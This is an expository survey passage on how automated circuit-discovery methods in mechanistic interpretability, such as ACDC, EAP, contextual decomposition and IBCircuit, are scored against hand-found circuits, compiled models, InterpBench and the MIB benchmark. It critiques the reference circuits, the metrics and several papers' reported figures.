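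A common compromise is to repeat the main test with a second ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses zeros for its main experiments and reruns them with means. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses means first and zeros as the check. With zeros, keeping only one comparison set of heads in a three-billion-parameter Llama model preserved performance well, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. Good performance in isolation can come from redundancy or from switching off heads that interfere.

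Other papers report several measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports KL divergence, accuracy, the effect of removing the circuit, and circuit size. It also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. All 75 of its circuits beat every random set, so passing this test is only weak evidence for a circuit. The test is still worth running because failing it would be strong evidence against one.

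When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, while Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence, mostly because they have different uses in mind. Logit difference helps a person interpret single heads because it adds up across heads and ignores irrelevant tokens. An algorithm that makes thousands of deletions needs a metric, such as KL divergence, that it cannot improve by making the circuit less like the model. It is reasonable to search with KL divergence, interpret the components with logit difference, and report both for the finished circuit.

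Reporting more scores also gives researchers more chances to pick a flattering one. Three metrics, three substituted values and two component types give 18 combinations, and a mediocre circuit may look excellent on one of them. Researchers can limit this by naming the main test in advance, provided they also report the other results when they are worse.

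## Using hand-found circuits to score discovery methods

A search program will return a circuit for any task, so its designers need a way to check whether the circuit is right. When Conmy and colleagues developed ACDC in 2023, nobody knew for certain which edges GPT-2 uses for any behaviour. The closest substitutes were circuits that researchers had traced by hand from input to output. IOI, greater-than and docstring completion all had such circuits, so they became the main test cases, along with two tiny models compiled from known programs.

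Later papers used the same tasks as ACDC so that their results could be compared with its results. By 2024, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* called the three tasks standard, but acknowledged that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect reference. Most of the benchmark's problems arise because the researchers who found those circuits were trying to explain a behaviour, not to label every edge in a model as right or wrong.

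### The ACDC algorithm

ACDC needs a graph of the model, clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold, τ. It then works through these steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start with the whole graph as the candidate circuit, and order the components from the output back to the input.
3. Take the first component and pick one of the edges leading into it.
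4. Send the saved corrupted value along that edge, run the candidate circuit on the clean prompts, and measure the KL divergence between its output and the full model's.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component, until none are left.

As a formula, ACDC deletes an edge if

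KL(model, circuit without the edge) − KL(model, circuit) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the candidate circuit's divergence is 0.200. Cutting one edge raises it to 0.204, so ACDC deletes that edge. Cutting the next would raise it to 0.230, so ACDC keeps that edge. Cutting a third lowers it to 0.198, so ACDC deletes it. ACDC always compares against the current circuit, so the threshold doesn't limit the total increase in divergence. A hundred deletions that each add 0.004 would add 0.4, nearly the whole divergence of the hand-found IOI circuit.

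The result also depends on the order in which edges are tested. Conmy and colleagues normally tested later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. On another task, which involved repeated text, they got better results by testing lower-numbered heads first. A head's number has no meaning, so the result of a single run can depend on an arbitrary choice.

ACDC is slow because it runs the model once for every edge it tests. One IOI search took eight minutes on an A100 GPU when each head counted as a single receiver. Searches that treated each head's queries, keys and values as separate receivers sometimes took several hours when they kept more than a tenth of the edges.

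### Turning agreement into a score

The threshold τ determines the size of the circuit. On the docstring task, ACDC kept 34 edges at τ = 0.095 and 258 at τ = 0.005. A fair comparison with the reference therefore has to cover a range of thresholds.

Each edge counts as either inside or outside the hand-found circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of inside edges that the search kept, and the false-positive rate is the share of outside edges that it kept. Here is an invented model with 14 edges, four of them inside the circuit.

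| Threshold | Inside edges kept | Outside edges kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Medium | 3 of 4 | 1 of 10 | 75% | 10% |
| Low | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up the agreement in one number. Conmy and colleagues joined the points with steps, so the curve stays level until it reaches the next point. In the example, this gives

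0.10 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.875

Perfect agreement scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 if the researcher tries enough thresholds. Trying enough thresholds matters because the curve is drawn in steps. Without the lowest threshold, the same search would score only 0.725, because the curve would have no point where the search finds the fourth edge.

### How well ACDC agreed with the references

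These are ACDC's edge AUCs on the three tasks.

| Metric | Substituted value | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Task's own metric | Corrupted prompt | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| KL divergence | Zero | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 |

Changing the metric or the ablation hardly affects results on the docstring task, but it can make them much worse on IOI and greater-than. On IOI, this is partly because a search for a high logit difference discards the negative name movers, which lower it.

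An AUC below 0.5 may not mean that a search did worse than guessing here. The greater-than circuit that Conmy and colleagues present in their abstract came from a search on probability difference, the setting with an AUC of 0.461. All 68 of its edges are in the 262-edge reference, which gives a true-positive rate of 26% with no false positives, far better than chance. The steps in the curve may account for much of the low score. Suppose a search finds 46% of the edges in the reference and keeps 2% of those outside it, and nobody tries a looser threshold. The steps give an AUC of about 0.45. Guessing about the remaining edges would produce a straight line from that point to the top-right corner, which gives 0.72.

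Conmy and colleagues' description of the docstring results doesn't fit their figures well. They write that KL divergence was fairly effective on every task except docstring, yet docstring has the highest AUC in the table. They also write that ACDC did better on docstring with the task's own metric than with KL divergence. This is true with zeros (0.929 against 0.906) but not with corrupted values (0.972 against 0.982), which the passage discusses, though the latter gap is too small to matter. The text may describe an earlier set of results.

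"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" also tested two older methods. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches components on or off, and head importance scoring ranks components with a gradient estimate. With KL divergence and corrupted values, ACDC had the highest edge AUC on all three tasks. With the tasks' own metrics, subnetwork probing had the highest on greater-than (0.812), and head importance scoring had the highest on IOI (0.836).

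Scoring by edges puts both older methods at a disadvantage, because they keep or drop whole components. Suppose one of them picks exactly the eight docstring heads that Heimersheim and Janiak found. Those heads, the input and the output have 464 edges between them, but the reference circuit has only 37, so at least 427 would count as errors, a false-positive rate of 32%. Conmy and colleagues therefore also report AUCs for components, and ACDC still scores highest on these with KL divergence and corrupted values.

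A method can also get a high AUC while returning a circuit made up mostly of wrong edges, because far more edges lie outside the hand-found circuit than inside it. For greater-than, 262 edges are inside and about 32,700 are outside. A search that kept 80% of the inside edges and 5% of the outside ones would look good on the curve, but its circuit would contain about 210 right edges and 1,630 wrong ones.

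### Where the reference edges come from

The original studies did not supply complete lists of edges, so Conmy and colleagues had to reconstruct them, in part by their own judgement.

| | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in the reference | 1,041 | 262 | 37 |
| Edges in the model | 32,923 | 32,923 | 1,377 |

For IOI, Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads. The reconstruction joins every head in one class to every head in the next, so the four S-inhibition heads and three name movers give twelve connections, even if some pairs don't communicate. It also includes all connections between these heads and the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact, so they could not tell from their final check which of those connections matter.

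The greater-than circuit includes every connection from earlier layers to the queries of the middle-layer heads. These would have made up more than half of the reference circuit, so Conmy and colleagues compromised by keeping only the ones from early MLPs. If a search finds a connection from an early attention head to one of these queries, it counts as a false positive, even though the original circuit contains it.

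For docstring, the 37 edges come from Heimersheim and Janiak's written explanation, which nobody had tested edge by edge before it became a reference.

### How a better circuit can lose marks

None of the three reference circuits fully matches its model's score. The docstring circuit is the most clearly flawed as a reference, because on average it favours a wrong name. A search that closely reproduces it will probably favour a wrong name too, and a search that corrects the error will score lower for differing from the reference. The last column below gives the minimum number of false-positive edges, assuming that the discovered circuit contains as many of the 37 reference edges as it can.

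| Docstring circuit | Edges | Logit difference | KL divergence | Minimum false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| ACDC, logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 61 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 221 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the reference and does about as badly on the task. The two larger circuits are much closer to the full model, whose logit difference is 0.48, but most of their edges count as mistakes. Some of their advantage comes from size, since a circuit that kept everything would match the model perfectly. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 98-edge circuit also beats the eight original heads with all 464 of their edges on both measures.

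Head 1.0 is an example of such a mistake. ACDC included it in the 34-edge circuit, but it isn't among the reference's eight heads. It is one of the heads that Heimersheim and Janiak added later.

Useless edges in a reference circuit are harder to notice than missing ones. If the reference includes a useless edge, every method that correctly drops it gets a lower true-positive rate. This has probably happened where twelve connections were drawn automatically between two classes of heads.

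### Overlap and faithfulness

Even if the reference list of edges were perfect, a circuit that differed from it by only a few edges could behave very differently. Suppose the reference circuit is a chain of three edges, from the input to head A, from A to head B, and from B to the output. A search that misses the middle edge has found two thirds of the circuit, but no information passes from the input to the output. If the model has a second chain with the same effect, a search that returns only the second chain shares no edges with the reference but may still be completely faithful.

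In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared EAP, which estimates an edge's effect from a single gradient, with EAP-IG, which averages several gradients. Both methods found circuits that shared many components with those from earlier patching studies, but EAP's circuits were less faithful. Hanna et al. concluded that researchers who use circuits to compare mechanisms should measure faithfulness instead of overlap.

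The difference between EAP and EAP-IG may be hard to see on the standard tasks. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* tests only EAP, on the grounds that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov had found EAP-IG comparable on those tasks.

The published circuits did badly on the strict tests from Shi and colleagues, but most of their edges may still be correct, because a circuit can fail the tests for equivalence and independence by omitting part of the mechanism. The results make it hard to justify counting every edge outside the reference circuits as an error.

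Their framework also includes a more lenient test, which a circuit passes if it is more faithful than a chosen fraction of random circuits. This test needs no reference circuit, so researchers can apply it to new circuits as well as published ones.

### Later methods on the same tasks

O'Neill and Bui replaced patching with a sparse autoencoder that compresses each attention head's output into a code. They trained it on ten prompts, half with the behaviour and half without. They included a head in the circuit if many of its codes appeared only on prompts with the behaviour. The process usually takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. The method had a higher AUC than ACDC in every comparison except the edge-level one on docstring, and it found the negative name movers.

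If a code appears only when a name is repeated, the head responds to the repetition, but the answer may not depend on the head. O'Neill and Bui therefore also replaced the outputs of all other heads with corrupted values and measured what was left.

| | Heads | IOI logit difference | Greater-than probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.55 | 76.96% |
| Hand-found circuit | 26 | 4.11 | 71.30% |
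| Autoencoder circuit | 40 | 3.62 | 76.54% |

(The paper gives 26 heads for the hand-found circuit on both tasks, but only the IOI circuit has that many.)

They describe their IOI circuit as slightly worse than the hand-found one because its logit difference is lower (3.62 compared with 4.11). But the full model's logit difference is 3.55, so their circuit is clearly better if the aim is to match the model. Its larger number of heads probably helps. They also chose the cut-off that agreed best with the reference, which a researcher studying a new behaviour could not do.

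Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen head and a part that doesn't. It uses fixed equations to carry both parts through the later layers, so a single pass shows how much the head contributes to the output or to another component. The method averaged an AUC of 0.97 on the three tasks, counting only attention heads, and ran in seconds, while ACDC often took hours. It ranks contributions to other heads by absolute size, which helps it find heads that work against the answer.

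*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* shows how easily a reference circuit can affect a score. Its list of IOI heads has 11.0 where the original study has 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. If the same mistake is in the code, a method that finds 11.10 gets a false positive and a miss. For docstring, the reference is the original eight heads. The paper's own circuit also includes 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3, which count as errors even though they are the three heads Heimersheim and Janiak added to improve their circuit. The paper's circuit gave the right name on 57% of the prompts the model gets right, compared with 54% for the reference.

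Some of the paper's other figures also need care. It gives a greater-than score of −2.095 with every head ablated, which is impossible for a probability difference. The same number appears in the docstring table, so somebody probably copied it by mistake. The test from Shi and colleagues showed that the circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random circuits were much larger, but the abstract misstates this as the circuits being 80% more faithful than random ones.

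Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, tested a method that needs no corrupted prompts for the search. It mixes noise into every component's output:

noisy output = λ × normal output + (1 − λ) × noise

Each component has its own λ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the λs together to keep the model's predictions close to the original while letting through as little information as possible. The components that end up with the least noise form the circuit. The experiments cover IOI and greater-than but not docstring.

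When the method chose attention heads, it matched the IOI reference better than ACDC did, but it was weaker than ACDC on greater-than. Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder to learn because it has many right answers instead of one. They did not test this explanation, and there are reasons to doubt it. The training target is the model's whole output distribution, which is just as well defined for greater-than as for IOI. When the method chose edges instead of heads, its greater-than circuits performed better than ACDC's, even though the task had just as many right answers. Greater-than may instead be poorly suited to a search limited to heads, because MLPs do most of the computation.

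In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a library with thirteen discovery methods. It has IOI and greater-than built in, but not docstring. They ran six of the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and checked how many of 15 reference heads were among each method's 15 highest-ranked components. On both faithfulness scores, 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

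| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted values | Faithfulness, zeros | Reference heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP, with an adaptive path | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 of 15 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 of 15 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 of 15 |

Contextual decomposition found none of the reference heads, although its circuit was highly faithful on both scores. The same method had come close to perfect agreement in the earlier paper. A likely reason for the difference is that the earlier test ranked only heads, whereas this one also ranked MLPs, which took twelve of the fifteen places. The IOI reference lists no MLPs, so none of those twelve could match it. That doesn't explain why the other three places went to heads outside the reference. CircuitKIT's version of the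 method also uses some approximations.

This is weaker evidence for a separate IOI mechanism than it looks, because the overlap covers only the top fifteen components. The faithfulness scores seem to come from larger circuits, which may include some of the reference heads ranked further down. There is also reason for caution about ACDC's low scores, which Seth and colleagues attribute to forcing its output into a fixed number of components. ACDC normally returns every edge that passes the threshold.

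### What an imperfect reference can still catch

An inexact hand-found circuit can still expose a discovery method that fails badly, which is the case for keeping such circuits as a benchmark. When Conmy and colleagues switched subnetwork probing from corrupted values to zeros, its AUC on greater-than fell from 0.806 to 0.163. Errors in the reference circuit could not plausibly explain a drop that large. Comparison with hand-found circuits also showed that searches systematically miss negative name movers, an omission that a score based only on logit difference would have rewarded.

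A reference circuit also helps because a faithfulness score can be misleading on its own. Conmy and colleagues shuffled parts of a trained network's weights, which destroyed the behaviour, and then used each method to search the damaged network for a circuit that reproduced the original network's output. Although no such circuit existed, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring with zero ablation still brought the output closer to the original. A method that can do this may also include false components in the circuits it finds in an intact network, and comparing those circuits with independent work is one way to notice.

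The hand-found circuits are good enough for scoring discovery methods in at least one respect, which is that people selected useful heads, even if they missed others. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports that these circuits were more faithful than circuits of the same size from either contextual decomposition or EAP.

Errors in the reference circuit limit how small a difference between methods the benchmark can detect. Suppose the true circuit has 100 of a model's 10,000 edges, and the reference has 80 of these and 20 wrong ones. A method that found the true circuit exactly, and ranked all other edges as equally unimportant, would have an AUC of about 0.90 if the points on the ROC curve were joined by straight lines. A method that reproduced the reference exactly, including its mistakes, would score 1. The benchmark could still distinguish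 either method from guessing, but a score of 0.95 would not show that a method was better than one that scored 0.90.

The real error rates are unknown, so ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing on IOI, 0.869 to 0.823, is weak evidence that it is the better method. Researchers can learn more from the edges where a search and the reference disagree. They can patch each one in the full model and in the circuit, then correct the reference where it was wrong.

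## Benchmarks with known circuits or larger models, and which task to use

To avoid relying on an imperfect reference circuit, researchers can build a model whose circuit they know in advance, or they can drop the reference and score each circuit on how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Building a model gives exact answers, but about an artificial model. Scoring by behaviour works on ordinary models, including some much larger than GPT-2 small, but it can't show which edges are wrong.

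### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that converts a program into transformer weights without training. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that a RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. Tracr turns operations that pair up positions into attention patterns, and operations that map each value to a new one into lookup tables.

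A common example, frac_prevs, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For "x a x b", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. An MLP first replaces each x with 1 and every other token with 0. An attention head in the next layer then attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, so it outputs the average of their values. At the third position, this is the average of 1, 0 and 1, or 2/3. The program shows which components the circuit needs and how they connect.

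Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, one that computes this fraction and one that reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but with corrupted prompts it missed the parts that depend only on position. Suppose the reversing model reads "a b c d". To produce its first output, it has to copy the fourth token (compiled models, unlike GPT-2, can let a position attend to later ones). If the corrupted prompt is "c a d b", the model still has to copy the fourth token. Patching the edge that carries the position number 4 therefore replaces it with another 4, so the output stays the same and ACDC deletes the edge. Zero ablation removes the 4 and breaks the output, so ACDC keeps the edge.

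Zero ablation is also unusually safe in these models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are already zero, so setting an unused component to zero rarely disturbs anything. This isn't true of GPT-2. The perfect scores therefore show that ACDC's search works, but they are poor evidence that zero ablation suits trained models.

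Compiled models are unrealistic in other ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they use only hard attention, in which a head either selects a position or ignores it. They often have more layers than the program needs, and their embeddings are much larger than those of ordinary transformers. A search method could do well by exploiting any of these quirks.

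### Training a model to follow a known circuit

InterpBench keeps the known circuits but replaces the compiled weights with trained ones. It contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. GPT-4 wrote most or all of the programs, for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching.

The training method builds on interchange intervention training. The researcher first assigns each step of the program to a component of the new model. During training, the computer picks two inputs, replaces one step's value on the first input with its value on the second, and makes the same swap in the assigned component. The loss penalises the model if its output then differs from the program's.

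This leaves a loophole, because nothing constrains the components without an assigned step. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2, and the model adds up the outputs of three components:

(3*x* + 2) + *x* − *x*

The first component performs the assigned step, and the other two cancel each other out. The model's output is always correct, and swapping the first component's value always has the expected effect. But patching only the second component also changes the output, so a search method would reasonably include it in the circuit, although the official answer leaves it out.

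Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping the values of unassigned components and penalising any change in the output. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. Each model has up to four heads per layer, more than the program needs, so that a circuit search can be tested on whether it excludes the unneeded ones. Compared with compiled models, these models have weights much more like those of ordinary trained models, and ACDC's results on them track its results on ordinary models more closely.

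On those 16 models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. This advantage had been hard to establish using hand-found circuits. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

The circuits in InterpBench are known only with respect to ablation that swaps in values from other inputs. The models were trained with this type of ablation, so a component not assigned to the circuit can still add a constant that the rest of the model depends on. When Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation instead, components outside the official circuit did affect the output. Zero ablation is suitable for the original compiled models, but InterpBench models should be ablated with values from other inputs. A researcher who uses the wrong type may blame the search method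 for the resulting errors.

The models are also very small, and each does only one job, whereas a head in GPT-2 may do many. The IOI model has duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover steps, but it lacks the negative and backup heads that caused most of the trouble in the real circuit.

### New uses for known circuits

Two benchmarks from 2026 use these models for purposes that hand-found circuits suit poorly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out what a circuit's components do. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, gives an agent one of 84 circuits and some example inputs and outputs. The agent runs experiments, assigns each component one of five roles, describes what the component does, and identifies the task the model performs. The program provides the right answers.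 Khan and colleagues left out IOI because an agent might remember the published findings instead of running experiments.

The best agent assigned the right role to 79% of the 163 components, but always answering "mapper" would score 44%, because 72 of them have that role. Written descriptions were harder, and the best agent scored 0.59 out of 1. The circuits average just under two components each, so the benchmark hardly tests whether an agent can follow a long chain like the one in IOI. In a more realistic test, the researchers gave agents a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, and the best agent correctly explained 8 of its 10 components.

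Most search methods start afresh on every model. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network on known circuits to recognise which edges belong to a circuit, then applied it to new cases. This requires far more known circuits than the few that people have traced by hand. Even InterpBench had too few, so the team trained models for 30 more programs, of which only 8 passed their checks.

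On 16 unseen cases, the network's median AUC was 0.946, falling to 0.926 when it could no longer pass information between connected edges. The gap is small and there were few cases, so this is weak evidence that the connections help. A separate method that needs no solved cases had a median AUC of 0.950. Nobody has shown that a network trained on these artificial circuits can recognise a circuit in an ordinary language model.

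### Scoring without a reference circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, took the second approach. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits mainly by faithfulness, so it can use models whose circuits nobody knows. It has a separate track for finding where a model stores a particular variable. The circuit track has four tasks:

- IOI.
- Arithmetic: adding or subtracting two numbers of up to two digits.
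- Multiple choice: questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered answers.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge: school science questions, also with four lettered answers, in an easy and a harder set.

Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively. They chose the others, which had been studied less, because methods developed on familiar tasks may improve only on those tasks. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They used GPT-2 small only for IOI, because it got 6% of the multiple-choice questions right and could not do arithmetic. For arithmetic they used only Llama, because Qwen and Gemma split numbers into single digits.

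The benchmark includes neither greater-than nor docstring completion. Mueller and colleagues give no reason and do not cite the original studies, but both tasks would fit badly. Greater-than has no natural pair of answers to compare, and two of the four models would split its years into digits. The docstring circuit is in a model that the benchmark does not use.

Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, so every method is tested on the same comparisons. In the circuit track, the corrupted IOI prompts change only the second mention of the repeated name, as Rai and colleagues did, so this track also misses the previous-token heads. However, the IOI data has 43 templates, and the private test set uses templates, names and objects absent from the public data, so it can detect a circuit that works only on familiar wordings.

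### What the area under the curve measures

Each method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The benchmark plots each circuit's normalised faithfulness against the proportion of edges kept, with the full model as the last point. Of the two scores described earlier, CPR is the area under this curve and CMD is the area between the curve and 1.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the area, and those with less than a tenth for only a tenth. Suppose a method's circuits in GPT-2 small have zero faithfulness up to 2% of the edges (about 640) and perfect faithfulness from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.03, close to the best scores on IOI. A low CMD therefore does not show that a method can find a circuit small enough for a person to study. Researchers who want such circuits should look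 at the left end of the curve.

These are some of the CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues, where lower is better. The first column of figures instead gives the AUC, where higher is better, on a small model they trained to follow a known IOI circuit.

| Method | Known IOI circuit (AUC) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Harder science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
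| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

These methods all score 0.02 or 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2, the most popular test case, so it can no longer separate them. Their scores differ clearly on the same task in Qwen. Patching every edge directly gives the best score in GPT-2 but a poor one in Qwen, and does worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for this method because it is slow, which may partly explain its poor results. It also measures each edge separately, so it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing many edges together.

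The results also cast doubt on a claim about InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues call it a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on the most advanced ones. But plain EAP did poorly on InterpBench and is among the best methods for IOI and arithmetic in Llama. EAP relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small ones, possibly because the models were trained to perfect scores. A method can therefore fail on InterpBench because of how its models were made.

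Faithfulness scores don't test completeness. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to measure it for ordinary models, which is partly why they included the known circuit.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team dropped edges whose effect changed sign when the prompts were resampled. Its method did well on most tasks, but its CMD for multiple choice in Llama was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for a standard EAP-IG baseline. Another team scored whole routes through the model instead of single edges. Its method had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen, so performance on one model was again a poor guide to performance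 on the other.

The third team combined existing methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP and from a slower method that learns which edges to prune. On the private test set, this raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, but the average CMD was 0.03, the same as for the baseline. (The baseline's CMD figures seem to belong to a different version of EAP-IG from the one named, which would make the comparison slightly too harsh on the new method.)

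A CPR of 1.83 means that, on the normalised scale, the circuits' preference for the right answer was on average 1.83 times as strong as the model's. Raising the CPR further therefore does not bring the circuits closer to the model.

The competition's main results tables are also unreliable for judging small gains. According to their captions, all scores come from the private test set, but the baseline scores match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set.

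### Studying one prompt at a time

Anthropic's work on attribution graphs doesn't use a dataset. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku one prompt at a time. They replaced its MLPs with a kind of transcoder and traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step on this prompt.

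The approach doesn't require a template or a corrupted prompt, so it can handle behaviour that is hard to reproduce a thousand times. It can also reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to look for. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path estimating the rough size of the answer and another working out its last digit. Mueller and colleagues instead tested the hypothesis that models doing addition record whether to carry a 1, and found at most faint signs of this in Llama and none in Gemma. These are different models, so the results don't conflict, but a search for the carried 1 could not have revealed the two paths.

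The main loss is generality. A graph for one prompt cannot show whether the model treats El Paso like Dallas, and a single prompt gives no variation from which to estimate an error. Researchers also choose which prompts to publish. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are not typical. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what a head moved but not why it attended to that word, which was the central question in IOI.

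A dataset can then be used to test a hypothesis from a single graph. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* did this by turning the Dallas prompt into a task with many cities, and found small groups of neurons that handle steps such as getting from a city to its state. This seems the best way to combine the two approaches, because it tests whether the hypothesis holds beyond the original prompt.

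### Comparing the tasks

The table adds two tasks, induction and arithmetic, to the three standard ones and compiled programs. In an induction task, the model continues repeated text. For arithmetic, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) provides a useful set of prompts, tested on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Model | Answer | Components exercised | Quality of reference | Cost | Known weakness |
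|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small; also larger models | One of two names | Mostly attention heads | Detailed, but incomplete and vague about MLPs | Low | Good methods now score alike in GPT-2 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Any of up to 97 years | Heads that move a number, MLPs that compare | Good for main components, weaker for edges | Low | Depends on the tokenizer; awkward metric |
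| Docstring | Four-layer model without MLPs | One argument name | Attention heads in a chain | Poor: favours a wrong name on average | Very low | The model is often wrong |
| Induction | Models with two or more layers | One repeated token | Previous-token and induction heads | Well-understood mechanism, no agreed list of edges | Very low | Too simple to test much else |
| Compiled tasks | Tiny compiled or specially trained models | Depends on the program | Heads and MLPs | Exact, for the matching ablation | Very low to run; hours to train a new model | One job per model; unnatural weights or gradients |
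| Arithmetic | Models with billions of parameters | A number | Heads that move numbers, MLPs that compute | No agreed complete circuit | High | Some tokenizers split the answer |

Compiled tasks are a good place to start debugging a new method, because the right circuit is known, which makes errors much easier to trace, and a run takes little time. Zero ablation suits the original compiled models, while InterpBench calls for patching in values from other inputs. Running the compiled list-reversing model with corrupted prompts is another useful check. A method based on patching should miss the parts that depend only on position, so if it finds them, the code may have a bug. Docstring completion is a sensible next step, because the model has few enough edges to patch individually and compare with the method's estimates. That comparison matters much more than agreement with the hand-found circuit.

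Comparing methods requires several tasks and at least two models, because a lead on IOI in GPT-2 alone is not convincing evidence that a method is better. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is the best starting point, since it fixes the prompts and keeps some of them private. Researchers should report CMD along with faithfulness at 1% or 2% of the edges, where the overall score is least informative. InterpBench adds a check on individual edges, though a poor result there for a gradient-based method should be double-checked. Greater-than is worth adding because MIB has no task with many right answers.

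Greater-than is still the best choice for studying what MLPs compute, because plotting start years against answers makes an MLP's role easy to see. Researchers can first use compiled tasks to check whether a method identifies MLPs correctly, since 120 of the 163 components in AgenticInterpBench are MLPs. But many of these MLPs only map one value to another, which is simpler than the overlapping effects of GPT-2's neurons. IOI and docstring completion are poor choices, because the IOI study left the MLPs largely unexplained and the docstring model has no MLPs.

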